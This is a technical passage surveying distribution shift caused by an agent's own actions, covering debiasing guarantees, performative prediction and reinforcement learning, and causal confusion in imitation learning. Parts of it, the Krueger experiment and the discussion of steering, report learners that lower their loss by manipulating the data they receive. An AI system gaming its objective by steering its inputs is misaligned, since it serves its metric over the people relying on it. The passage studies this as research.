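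"Holding the policy fixed" means fixing the rule, but the actions may still change. *Policy Regularization on Globally Accessible States in Cross-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example from a driving simulator, where good policies drive fast on empty roads and slowly in dense traffic to avoid collisions. Speed is part of the state, so the visited states differ. If a single policy slows down whenever it detects other cars, the swap test attributes the whole difference to the traffic, even though the agent does the braking. If an engineer trains a separate policy for each city, the test attributes part of the difference to the policy.

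The robot's new surroundings do not count as a shift under every definition. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) limit the term to changes in five mechanisms: the starting states, the observations, the implementation of the policy, the environment's response and the reward. They exclude changes in visited states that come only from updating the policy's parameters. Retraining the robot therefore causes no shift, but compressing its network to run on a cheaper chip does if the compression changes which actions the robot chooses.

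The definition is suitable for stating which disturbances a robustness claim has been tested against. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, because Wibowo and colleagues accept that learning changes which states the agent visits. But an engineer who wants to know whether last month's test images still represent the robot's inputs has to count that change, whatever its source.

### Busy streets at night

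Some spurious cues in an agent's data come from the environment rather than the agent's actions. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that learns to drive where the streets are busy by day and quiet at night. Brightness and traffic do not affect each other, but both depend on a confounder, an unobserved common cause, in this case the sun and human activity. A policy that learned to expect quiet streets in the dark may fail when a special event brings heavy traffic at night.

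In their model, the world draws a confounder $c_t$ from a distribution $P^c_t$ at each step, and the next state depends on the current state, the action and $c_t$. The researchers look for the policy with the best worst-case return over a set $\mathcal U^\sigma(P^c)$ of confounder distributions within distance σ of the training one:

$$\max_\pi\;\inf_{P\in\,\mathcal U^\sigma(P^c)}\;\mathbb E_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t r_t(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

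Under the swap test, the change counts as coming from the world, because two different drivers in the same city face the same calendar of events. A car that runs its errands after dark sees more dark streets than one that goes out at noon, but its schedule doesn't change how quiet those streets are.

Unlike group DRO, this objective includes the agent's influence. The expectation is over both π and P, so each candidate policy is evaluated by its return in the states it would visit. However, the model assumes that the confounder's distribution doesn't depend on the car's state or actions. A fleet of cheap driverless taxis that drew people out at night would break that assumption.

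The confounder is unobserved, so the researchers approximate its effect. Their algorithm replaces one component of a recorded state, such as brightness, with the value from another recorded state that differs a lot in that component but little in the rest. A learned model then predicts the next state and reward, and the policy trains on a mixture of real and altered data.

The tests covered eight simulated driving and robot-arm tasks. A score of 1 equals what soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, earns in the training environment. When the correlation changed, soft actor-critic scored between 0.08 and 0.81, and the new algorithm scored between 0.61 and 1.04. On the brightness task, the scores were 0.56 and 0.99. In the unchanged environments, the new algorithm still scored at least 0.92. The gains are large, but the states were short lists of numbers rather than camera images, and swapping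 components can also destroy a genuine causal link.

The researchers set up each shift in advance. In one task, Ding and colleagues kept a red block on the right throughout training and moved it to the left for the test. The CoinRun test in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* was also exogenous, since the researchers moved the coin.

### Monsters that the agent removes

Shah and colleagues built a game in which the experimenter doesn't have to rearrange anything. An agent walks on a 14 by 14 grid with five monsters, five shields and five apples. It gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. The best policy is therefore to collect shields while monsters remain, and then collect apples.

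The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, and then ran it for 200 steps. Trained agents often destroy all the monsters after the first 25 steps, which puts this agent in a situation it rarely met in training. It kept collecting shields, taking more of them and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. "Collect apples and shields" had been a good proxy goal while there were monsters. The agent did partly switch to apples, taking somewhat fewer shields and more apples than a pure shield collector would.

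The agent itself removes the monsters. A monster is destroyed only when it touches a shielded agent, so if the agent avoided every shield, five monsters would remain on the grid for all 200 steps. But the researchers, not the agent, lengthened the episode. Varying the agent's behavior and the episode length separately gives four cases.

| Policy | 25 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids shields | Monsters present | Monsters present |
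| Collects shields | Monsters almost always present | Monsters often gone after the first 25 steps |

Neither change alone clears the grid of monsters. The splitting formula assigns the whole effect to whichever change comes last, so there is no single answer to how much of the shift the agent caused. Shah and colleagues attribute the shift solely to running the agent longer. This is true of their agent, whose policy stayed the same, but a longer run would not have removed the monsters for an agent that ignored shields.

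The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen without a researcher arranging it. In a comment on the post *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a member of the team, writing from memory, says they had this mechanism in mind from the start and adjusted the game quite a bit to get a clean result. At first the agent ran away from the monsters, so they made the monsters faster.

### The argument and its objections

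The case against relying on a debiasing guarantee for an agent has three premises.

1. The guarantee covers a certain set of test distributions.
2. The distribution that the agent meets after the repair depends on the repaired policy.
3. Nothing in the debiasing method keeps that distribution inside the set.

The guarantee may therefore no longer hold once the agent acts, although the agent can still perform well without it.

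Group DRO may cover the shift that an agent causes. Sagawa and colleagues define its uncertainty set to contain every mixture of the training groups, including any mixture the agent's actions produce. If the agent spends all its time in its worst group, its error rate is the worst-group error, which the engineer already planned for. Group DRO therefore keeps its guarantee if every state the agent can reach lies in a training group and the distribution within each group stays the same.

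Both conditions are hard to meet. The study where the robot works, with its table legs and cables, may not belong to any training group. The contents of a group can also change while its name stays the same. Suppose 90% of the training pictures of dark carpet are taken from the doorway, where the software errs 2% of the time, and 10% are taken from close up, where it errs 30% of the time. The group's error is 4.8%. Once the robot works in the study, 90% of its carpet pictures are close-ups, and the group's error rises to 27.2%. Separate groups for doorway and close-up pictures would have given a bound of 30%, which would still hold, but the engineer would have had to foresee the difference. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) addresses the case where the distributions within groups are uncertain.

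The other families of methods tolerate less of this shift. Reweighting prepares a model for one data mixture, which changes as soon as the agent changes how it spends its time. Invariant risk minimization allows interventions on anything except the label, but if the label is whether a patch of floor is dirty, a cleaning robot intervenes on the label by cleaning.

**The training data may already come from the agent.** In on-policy training, an agent learns from runs of its current policy, so its data change as the policy changes. This removes much of the mismatch, but the data contain only the states that the agent's policies reached during training, in that environment and within that horizon. For example, the shield collector learned from its own runs for at least three billion steps, though no run lasted longer than 25 steps.

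Continual training does not prevent distribution shift. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, the agent learns the whole time, with no separate test phase, and earns a point for each tree it chops down. New trees appear more often when more are standing. By their formula, the chance of a new tree is about 29% with nine trees left, 9% with one and one in a million with none.

At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster was always better. As its skill grew, it cut down every tree in most copies of the game, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to spare the last few. The data that could correct the policy therefore arrived only after the policy had destroyed the forest. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth to zero, the trees never came back.

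**The agent may stay inside the set even if no one constrains it.** This depends partly on training, because some training methods reward a program for changing its own inputs. Krueger and colleagues demonstrate this with a program that predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so the best prediction is zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number makes the other constant at the next step, and so easier to predict. Ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this. Population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst of several learners with copies of the best, could produce programs that did. Moving the learners between copies of the environment prevented this here but did not work well in a simulated news recommender.

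The change can also be welcome. Krueger and colleagues mention a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works, the drivers brake, and there are fewer collisions left to predict.

### A repair that keeps the agent out of trouble

A small model shows when an agent's influence on its own data helps. In this model, a state is covered if the training data represent it well. The agent errs in 2% of its steps in covered states, and each of these errors takes it to uncovered states. There it errs in 50% of its steps, and at each step it has a 0.1 probability of returning to covered states.

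Let p be the error rate in covered states, q the error rate in uncovered states, r the probability of return and u the long-run share of time in uncovered states. In the long run, the agent leaves the covered states as often as it comes back:

$$(1-u)\,p = u\,r \quad\Rightarrow\quad u=\frac{p}{p+r}=\frac{0.02}{0.12}=\frac16$$

The overall error rate is the average over both regions:

$$(1-u)\,p+u\,q=\tfrac56\times 0.02+\tfrac16\times 0.5=0.10$$

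An engineer now repairs the agent and halves its error in covered states to 1%. On a stored test set of covered states, this is an improvement of one percentage point. In the environment, the overall error falls from 10% to about 5.5%, because the agent also enters uncovered states less often. If the share of uncovered states had stayed at 1/6, as it would for a classifier, the error would have fallen only to about 9.2%, so most of the benefit comes from the change in which states the agent visits.

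The same repair can make things worse if it leads the agent somewhere new, as when the robot entered the study. Suppose the repaired agent errs in 1% of covered steps but moves to uncovered states in 5% of those steps, either through an error or because it can now do more.

| Case | Time in uncovered states | Overall error |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| Covered error halved, share of uncovered states fixed by the world | 16.7% | 9.2% |
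| Covered error halved, uncovered states entered only through errors | 9.1% | 5.5% |
| Covered error halved, uncovered states entered in 5% of covered steps | 33.3% | 17.3% |

With these numbers, the repair neither helps nor hurts overall when the agent enters uncovered states in about 2.2% of its covered steps. The stored test result is 1% in all three repaired cases, so the engineer cannot use it to determine whether the agent is above or below that rate.

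A short rollout can also understate the error. If the unrepaired agent starts in a covered state and runs for only ten steps, it spends about 6.6% of its time in uncovered states, and its error is about 5.2%, roughly half the long-run figure. In the monster game, too, the problem appeared after the training horizon.

### Mistakes that remain in the history and in the world

Language models show a similar pattern when their own mistakes become part of their input. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigns a whole number to each word. At every turn, the model received a word and reported the running total. The researchers wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100.

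Accuracy fell as the number of errors in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they also got worse as errors accumulated. So a mistake raises the chance of the next one, as in the model with covered and uncovered states.

Not all language models show this effect. Versions of the Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In the terms of the small model, their error rate was the same in both regions. Sinha and colleagues suggest that such models attend less to their old answers, or that reinforcement learning has trained them to succeed at the task instead of continuing the pattern. For models that answer directly, deleting the earlier history reduced the effect.

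That remedy is riskier for an agent that uses tools, because its mistakes also persist outside the history. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, separate mistakes in the history from those outside it. They saved 319 situations in which an agent filling in a plan had entered a wrong value. They then let another model, GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5, take over and measured the share of the next few entries that ended up correct.

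A note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value raised this share to 66%, from 51% with an uninformative note of the same length. When the researchers instead rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value, while the plan still held the wrong one, the share fell from 50% to 44%. The correct value was visible in both cases. (The two edits differ in other ways too, such as who appears to be speaking, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of truth.)

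Their second experiment is a swap test. They stopped an agent in a set of simulated apps after it had written to a database. They then independently varied whether the write was really in the database and whether the confirmation message in the history reported success or failure. The table shows how often the model that took over completed the whole task.

| Message in the history | Write missing from the database | Write present in the database |
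|---|---|---|
| Failure | 45% | 38% |
| Success | 28% | 49% |

The effect of a success message depends on whether the write is in the database. The effect is −17 points when the write is missing and +11 points when it is present, so an evaluation with a single fixed database would have found only one of the two effects. The pattern was clear in six of the eight models the researchers tried.

The researchers created the mismatch between message and database themselves, since all 72 successful writes in their original runs had taken effect. The mismatch arose on its own in the planning task, where 393 of the 1,074 plans that agents declared finished contained a wrong value that the agent's own history listed as successfully entered.

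Such a history makes it harder for an agent to return to covered states. If a clean-looking record halved the probability of return in the small model, from 0.1 to 0.05 per step, the agent would spend 29% of its time in uncovered states instead of 17%. Its overall error would rise from 10% to almost 16%, even though its error rate in each state would stay the same.

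## Performative prediction: when deploying a model changes the data

Even a program that only makes predictions can change the data it receives later. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative and study what happens when the test distribution depends on the model. Their main tool is the distribution map D(θ), which gives the data that result from deploying the model with parameters θ. A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

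$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

In ordinary training, θ appears only in the loss. Here it also determines the data, which leads to two different notions of a good model:

$$\theta_{PO}=\arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)],\qquad \theta_{PS}=\arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

The performatively optimal model, θ_PO, has the lowest performative risk. The performatively stable model, θ_PS, has the lowest loss on the data that result from deploying it, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

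### A coin that follows its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. The coin has a visible feature X, which is either 1 or −1. A model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the coin then lands heads with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX. The number ε measures how strongly the coin follows the forecast. With squared loss, the performative risk works out to

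$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\tfrac14-2\mu\theta+(1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2$$

Let μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. Training on tosses made before any deployment gives θ = μ = 0.2. A stable model must satisfy θ = μ + εθ, so θ = μ/(1−ε), or about 0.222. Minimizing the performative risk gives θ = μ/(1−2ε) = 0.25.

| Solution | θ | Forecast of heads when X = 1 | Actual probability after deployment | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
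| Ordinary | 0.200 | 70.0% | 72.0% | 0.2020 |
| Stable | 0.222 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0.2006 |
| Optimal | 0.250 | 75.0% | 72.5% | 0.2000 |

The stable forecast is exactly right, and the optimal one is 2.5 points too high, but the optimal forecast has the lower loss because it makes the coin less random. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, whose main title is also *Performative Prediction*, distinguishes learning, which is fitting the current data, from steering, which is changing the data. Moving from the stable to the optimal forecast raises the loss on the current tosses by about 0.0008 (learning) and lowers it by about 0.0014 by changing the coin (steering). The programs in Krueger and colleagues' experiment also steered when they made one of their target numbers constant. Because steering can lower the loss, a low performative risk is not always desirable. For example, a lender could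 predict very accurately by setting interest rates that drove every doubtful borrower into default.

An engineer can check stability by collecting data under the current model and retraining. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that checking optimality requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data its own deployment would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data collected at a stable point never contradict the model, even if a better one exists.

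### When retraining settles down

The usual response to shifting data is to retrain on the newest data. Perdomo and colleagues call the idealised version repeated risk minimization:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

For the coin, this gives θ = 0, 0.2, 0.22, 0.222 and so on. Each round reduces the distance to the stable point tenfold.

In general, convergence depends on how sharply the data react. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if

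$$W_1\big(D(\theta),D(\theta')\big)\le\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert_2\quad\text{for all }\theta,\theta'$$

Here $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The convergence theorem also requires the loss to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in θ at a rate of at least some c > 0, and requires its gradient to change by at most β per unit of change in the data or in θ.

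The proof compares two deployed models a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so the gradients of the two training problems differ by at most βεd. With curvature c, a gradient difference of that size moves the minimum by at most βεd/c. If ε < c/β, each round of retraining therefore brings the two models closer together, and repeated retraining converges to a single stable point:

$$\lVert\theta_k-\theta_{PS}\rVert\le\left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{c}\right)^k\lVert\theta_0-\theta_{PS}\rVert$$

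Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the three conditions is missing. Suppose a model predicts a single number θ between 0 and 1 with squared loss, and the outcome is 0 when θ is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The map from θ to the outcome jumps at 1/2, so no finite ε exists. There is no stable point, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever and has a loss of 1 every time, although a constant prediction of 1/2 would have a loss of only 1/4.

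When the loss also changes by at most $L_z$ per unit of change in the data, every stable point lies within $2L_z\varepsilon/c$ of every optimal one, so the choice between them matters less when the data react weakly to the model. But the training loss of a neural network is not strongly convex in its parameters, so these theorems cover models such as regularised logistic regression but not the image networks used in the debiasing benchmarks.

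Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender with 18,357 real borrower records, in which borrowers could alter three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining converged within a few rounds when borrowers reacted weakly but failed to converge when they reacted strongly. The borrowers' reactions came from a formula, however, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a distribution map in the real world.

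### Users who leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, had already applied a debiasing method to data that depend on the model. In their setting, people who get bad results from a service stop using it, and the company retrains on the users who remain. If $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ is the expected number of users from group k in round t, then

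$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\big)+b_k,\qquad \alpha_k^{(t)}=\frac{\lambda_k^{(t)}}{\sum_j\lambda_j^{(t)}}$$

Here $R_k$ is the group's average loss, ν is the fraction of users who stay given that loss, $b_k$ is the number of newcomers, and $\alpha_k$ is the group's share of the data. The model changes the shares but not the kind of examples each group provides. Group DRO tolerates this kind of shift, even when the model causes it.

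In their first example, each of two groups forms a cluster of points, and one straight boundary classifies both well. Both groups start with 1,000 users and gain 1,000 newcomers per round, and users leave at a rate equal to their group's error. The system starts fair, but chance fluctuations leave slightly fewer users in the right-hand cluster, so the next model fits the left-hand cluster slightly better, and the difference grows. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data come from the right-hand cluster.

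The newcomers do not prevent this. A group with a constant error rate R settles at b/R users, where departures equal arrivals. A group with 50% error settles at 2,000 users and one with 1% error at 100,000, so the first makes up only 2% of the data even though both groups recruit equally.

Hashimoto and colleagues derive a condition for when a fair state is unstable. If K groups have equal size and equal loss R, the state is unstable when

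$$\rho_{\max}\left(\nabla L\,H^{-1}\nabla L^\top\right)>\frac{1-\nu(R)}{-\nu'(R)/K}$$

where ∇L contains the gradient of each group's loss, H is the curvature of the average loss, and $\rho_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue in absolute value. The left side measures how much a change in the shares affects the groups' losses, and the right side measures how much of this effect the system can absorb.

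They apply the condition to a service that gives everyone the same number θ, although half of the users want −1 and the other half want 1. The loss is the squared difference, and a fraction $e^{-R}$ of users stay. The average-loss solution θ = 0 treats both groups equally, but the left side of the condition is 4 and the right side is 2(e − 1), or about 3.4. Suppose the second group grows to 51% of users. Retraining moves θ to 0.02, which lowers that group's loss from 1 to about 0.96 and raises the other's to 1.04. After departures and arrivals, the larger group makes up 51.1% of users, so its lead over an even split has grown by a tenth in one round.

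To prevent this without group labels, Hashimoto and colleagues minimize the worst loss over all distributions near the current one:

$$R_{\mathrm{dro}}(\theta;r)=\sup_{Q\ll P,\;D_{\chi^2}(Q\|P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta;Z)],\qquad r=\left(\frac1\alpha-1\right)^2$$

The chi-squared divergence $D_{\chi^2}$ is the average squared difference between the density ratio of Q to P and 1. In a group that makes up a share α of the data, no example is more than 1/α times as common as in the data overall. A group that makes up at most half of the data therefore lies within the radius r, so its loss cannot exceed $R_{\mathrm{dro}}$. For a minority of 20%, the radius is 16. The engineer needs to know only a lower bound on the smallest group's share. In practice, training ignores examples with a loss below some threshold and gives extra weight to those far above it.

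The bound still applies in the next round if the loss in every group stays low enough to keep each group's share from falling below the assumed minimum. Suppose two groups gain equal numbers of new users, users leave at a rate equal to their error, and at least 10% of each group leaves per round. An error of at most 25% then keeps a group's share above 20%. Hashimoto and colleagues concede that such a condition is hard to verify in practice. In their simulation of the two clusters, the robust model kept about 80% accuracy on the minority, while in most runs ordinary retraining quickly lost accuracy after 300 rounds.

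The bound holds only if the test distribution Q stays within the support of the training distribution P (Q ≪ P). This condition still holds when users leave, but it fails when a robot enters a room absent from its training images, no matter how large the radius is.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested a text autocomplete system with people. They trained language models on 366,361 tweets in different mixtures of African-American English and Standard American English. Then 1,000 paid participants each retyped ten tweets with one of the systems and reported whether they would keep using it. With robust training, median satisfaction for the minority dialect rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and retention rose from 0.7 to 0.85, with only slight losses for the majority. However, the researchers used the survey answers to simulate users staying or leaving in each round, and they assigned tweets in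 a dialect to participants instead of recruiting its speakers. The participants' comments suggest they especially valued completions of slang, which the training loss did not measure.

### Robust retraining and missing labels

Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, combined the robust loss with the retraining theorem. They proved that repeated robust training converges to a stable point if the worst-case distributions also change only gradually with θ. In an artificial population in which 80% of people belonged to group A and no single linear classifier suited both groups, the stable points differed greatly.

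| Training, weakest reaction (ε = 0.01) | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 89.3% | 54.0% | 83.4% |
| Robust loss | 68.7% | 67.0% | 68.4% |

Both models are stable, so convergence alone does not show that a minority is well served. The robust model is 13 points better for group B but more than 20 points worse for group A.

*Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls the assumptions behind that theorem unrealistic. It also objects that such an uncertainty set, built around a finite sample, contains no continuous distribution, so it may not contain the true one. This is the support problem again. The paper's own sets can include examples absent from the sample, such as those within a chosen earth mover's distance. Such a set could cover a carpet slightly darker than any in the photographs, but an entirely unfamiliar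 room might be too far away.

*Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (Xue and Sun, 2024) deals with uncertainty about the distribution map. The engineer starts from an estimated map and minimizes the worst performative risk over all maps whose predicted data stay within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of the estimate's. This worst-case risk is an upper bound on the true risk if the true map is among them. Because the divergence is infinite for any map that puts data outside the estimate's support, an estimate that wrongly rules out the study gives no protection once the robot enters that room.

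Retraining can also fail because the model determines which labels the engineer sees. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining on accepted cases alone can end as far from the right solution as the parameter space allows, even when the population does not react to the model. In their example, every applicant would repay, 90% have x = −1, and 10% have x = 1. The model's score is θx, with θ between 0 and B, and the bank accepts applicants who score at least zero. The best fit to all applicants is θ = 0. Once the bank deploys any positive θ, it sees repayments only from applicants with x = 1, and retraining on them pushes θ to B.

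The cleaning robot has the same problem. It can see the dark carpet from the kitchen, but it has to enter the room to find out that the carpet is not a staircase. If its software classifies the carpet as stairs, the robot stays out and never gets the label that would correct the error.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose assigning each rejected applicant a range of possible repayment probabilities and training the model against the worst case in that range. Repayment data from similar applicants whom the bank accepted narrow the range. The resulting models stay within a bounded distance of the stable point, and in a lending simulation they performed nearly as well as models retrained with every label. The method requires a limit on how much repayment probability can differ between similar applicants, and that limit cannot be determined from accepted applicants alone.

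### Two corridors

Perdomo and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, is a case of performative prediction. The model is a policy, and D(θ) is the distribution of states and actions that result from running it. Reinforcement learning fits the definitions, but ε-sensitivity can fail even in a very simple environment.

Suppose an agent starts at a junction between two corridors that are one unit apart in state space. It goes right if θ > 0 and left otherwise, then spends the remaining nine of its ten steps in that corridor. Two policies with θ on opposite sides of zero then have state distributions 0.9 apart, however close their values of θ are.

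| Parameters compared | Distance between parameters | Distance between state distributions | Smallest ε that would suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 and 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| −0.005 and 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 90 |
| −0.0005 and 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 900 |

The last column grows without limit, so no finite sensitivity constant exists. Valdrighi and colleagues note that thresholds in a bank's decisions can cause the same problem. But if the applicants' scores are spread smoothly, a tiny change in θ flips only a few of the bank's decisions. The agent, however, meets the same junction in every episode, so one flipped action changes nearly all of its data.

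If the agent randomizes its choice, the sensitivity constant ε is finite again. When the agent goes right with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta/\tau})$, the map is ε-sensitive with ε = 0.225/τ. For a loss with β = c, the convergence theorem then requires τ > 0.225. At τ = 0.225, an agent with θ = 0.5 goes left about 10% of the time.

We can also measure the distance between models by their behaviour instead of their parameters, as some of the work that Kehrenberg and colleagues review does. By that measure, the two policies in each row differ completely, and a constant of 0.9 is enough. The jump then occurs in the training step, because a tiny change in the corridors' estimated rewards can change which action is best.

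Without a finite constant, the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining converges, but it still may. If the right corridor always gives more reward, an agent that learns this keeps going right. If cleaning a corridor makes its reward lower than the other's, retraining can send the agent back and forth forever, as in the example where the outcome jumps at 1/2.

A mixture of models can be stable even when no single model is. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves this for any distribution map, including maps with jumps. The learner runs a no-regret algorithm, one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, and picks at random among all the models it has deployed. In the example with a jump, a mixture of predictions just above and just below 1/2 is almost stable. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal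 Model Deployments* (2026), the number of models the learner must deploy grows polynomially with the required precision.

### Environments that respond to the policy

The theory of performative reinforcement learning avoids the two-corridor problem by requiring the environment, rather than the distribution of visited states, to vary smoothly. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) let the policy π change the environment's transition probabilities $P_\pi$ and rewards $r_\pi$, as when pedestrians adapt to driverless cars. Their sensitivity condition limits how fast P and r change with the occupancy measure d, which records how often the agent takes each action in each state. The two corridors stay the same whichever way the agent turns, so both sensitivity constants are zero, even though the visited states change almost completely. Any optimal policy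 in such a fixed environment is also stable.

When the environment does respond, stable and optimal policies can differ here too. Suppose there is one state and two actions, and a policy takes action a with probability θ. Action a then gives a reward of 1/2 − εθ per step, and action b gives 1/2 + εθ. Always choosing b is stable and gives an average reward of 0.5 per step. With ε = 0.2, choosing action a 25% of the time raises the average to 0.525, because it increases the reward for b. But b then gives 0.55 and a only 0.45, so retraining would return to always choosing b, and the average would fall back to 0.5. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier work for settling for stable policies and seeks the optimal one.

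For retraining to converge, the learner's response must be smooth as well. Mandal and colleagues achieve this by subtracting a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert d\rVert_2^2$ from the return, which discourages the policy from concentrating on a few states and actions. Their theorem requires

$$\lambda>\frac{12\,S^{3/2}(2\varepsilon_r+5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}$$

where S is the number of states, $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ are the sensitivities of rewards and transitions, and γ is the discount factor, by which each later step's reward counts less. With ten states, γ = 0.9, $\varepsilon_r$ = 0.01 and $\varepsilon_p$ = 0.001, λ must exceed about 266,000. If the reward is at most 1 per step, the total return is at most 10, so the penalty would swamp it. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, and retraining may converge with a much smaller penalty, but the theorem does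 not promise a useful policy in this case.

Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, drops the sensitivity condition and uses mixtures of policies. A mixture is globally stable if no fixed alternative policy would earn more on average in the environments the mixture produces. Local stability compares actions only in the states the deployed policies visit, weighted by how often they visit them. Mandal proves that a simple learning rule reaches local stability for any mapping from policies to environments, even one with abrupt jumps, but that global stability can be impossible.

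The counterexample is a chain of stages that the agent must survive. At each stage, one of two actions is safe and the other is fatal with some probability, for example 20%. The safe action depends on the deployed policy, because the environment is always the version in which that policy survives less often. Suppose there are ten stages and a mixture of two policies that choose almost evenly, one leaning slightly towards each action. Both policies survive each stage with probability of about 0.9 and the whole chain with probability of about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. An alternative policy that always takes the first action survives for certain in one version and with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, in the other, for an average of 55% across the two versions.

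Changing the action at a single stage gains nothing, because (1 + 0.8)/2 is also 0.9. The advantage comes entirely from repeating the choice over many steps, so the result for mixtures of prediction models doesn't apply here. Mandal proves that such an advantage exists for every mixture in this environment.

Global stability is possible up to a fixed error if every policy's transition probabilities stay within a total difference $\varepsilon_P$ of some reference environment. The guaranteed error is $\gamma\varepsilon_P/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is zero in a fixed environment because $\varepsilon_P$ is zero. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_P = 0.01$, the error is 9 out of a maximum return of 10, so the guarantee is almost useless. Mandal's lower bound for learners with limited trial runs is about 0.011 here, which leaves a wide range for the true difficulty.

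Even in a fixed environment, the learner has to find out what the environment is like. Mandal and colleagues assume that the data from the deployed policy overlap sufficiently with what other policies would do. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) makes a similar assumption for larger environments. Mandal's algorithm for global stability starts trial runs from every state with every action, while the algorithm for local stability needs such runs only from states that the current policy visits. An engineer can have the cleaning robot try each action in the kitchen, but can start a trial in the study only by carrying the robot there or letting it cross the dark carpet.

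## Imitation learning: when past actions become a misleading cue

An engineer who cannot let a robot explore on its own can ask a person to demonstrate the task. In imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert, such as a human driver. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, treats the recordings as a labelled data set. Each input is what the expert saw at one step, and its label is the action the expert took. If π* is the expert's policy, cloning picks

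$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi^*}}\left[\ell(\pi(s),\pi^*(s))\right]$$

Behavioral cloning trains a classifier to minimize average loss, with actions as the classes, so an engineer can apply classifier debiasing methods to it directly. But the loss is averaged over $d^{\pi^*}$, the distribution of states the expert visits, while the clone's own actions will later affect which states it visits.

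### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example of the problem. A network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking so well in the recordings that the network learns to brake only when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network doesn't brake even for a pedestrian in front of the car. A second network, trained with the dashboard covered, has less information but drives well.

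The brake light is a spurious cue because it is an effect of braking, not a reason for it. It differs from the grass behind a cow in that the policy itself switches it on and off.

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input in five standard tasks. They added it to the state as an extra number in MountainCar and Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and drew it on the screen as a symbol in the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The comparison policies had the same networks and demonstrations but no information about the previous action. All policies reached near-zero error on held-out expert data, but those with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward or never earned it. In Pong, they had a lower validation loss than the comparison policies but earned less reward when they played.

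The paper also reproduces a result by Dequan Wang and colleagues from a realistic driving game, where some policies received the car's past positions and others did not. Lower perplexity means better prediction of the expert's actions.

| Input | Perplexity on held-out data | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
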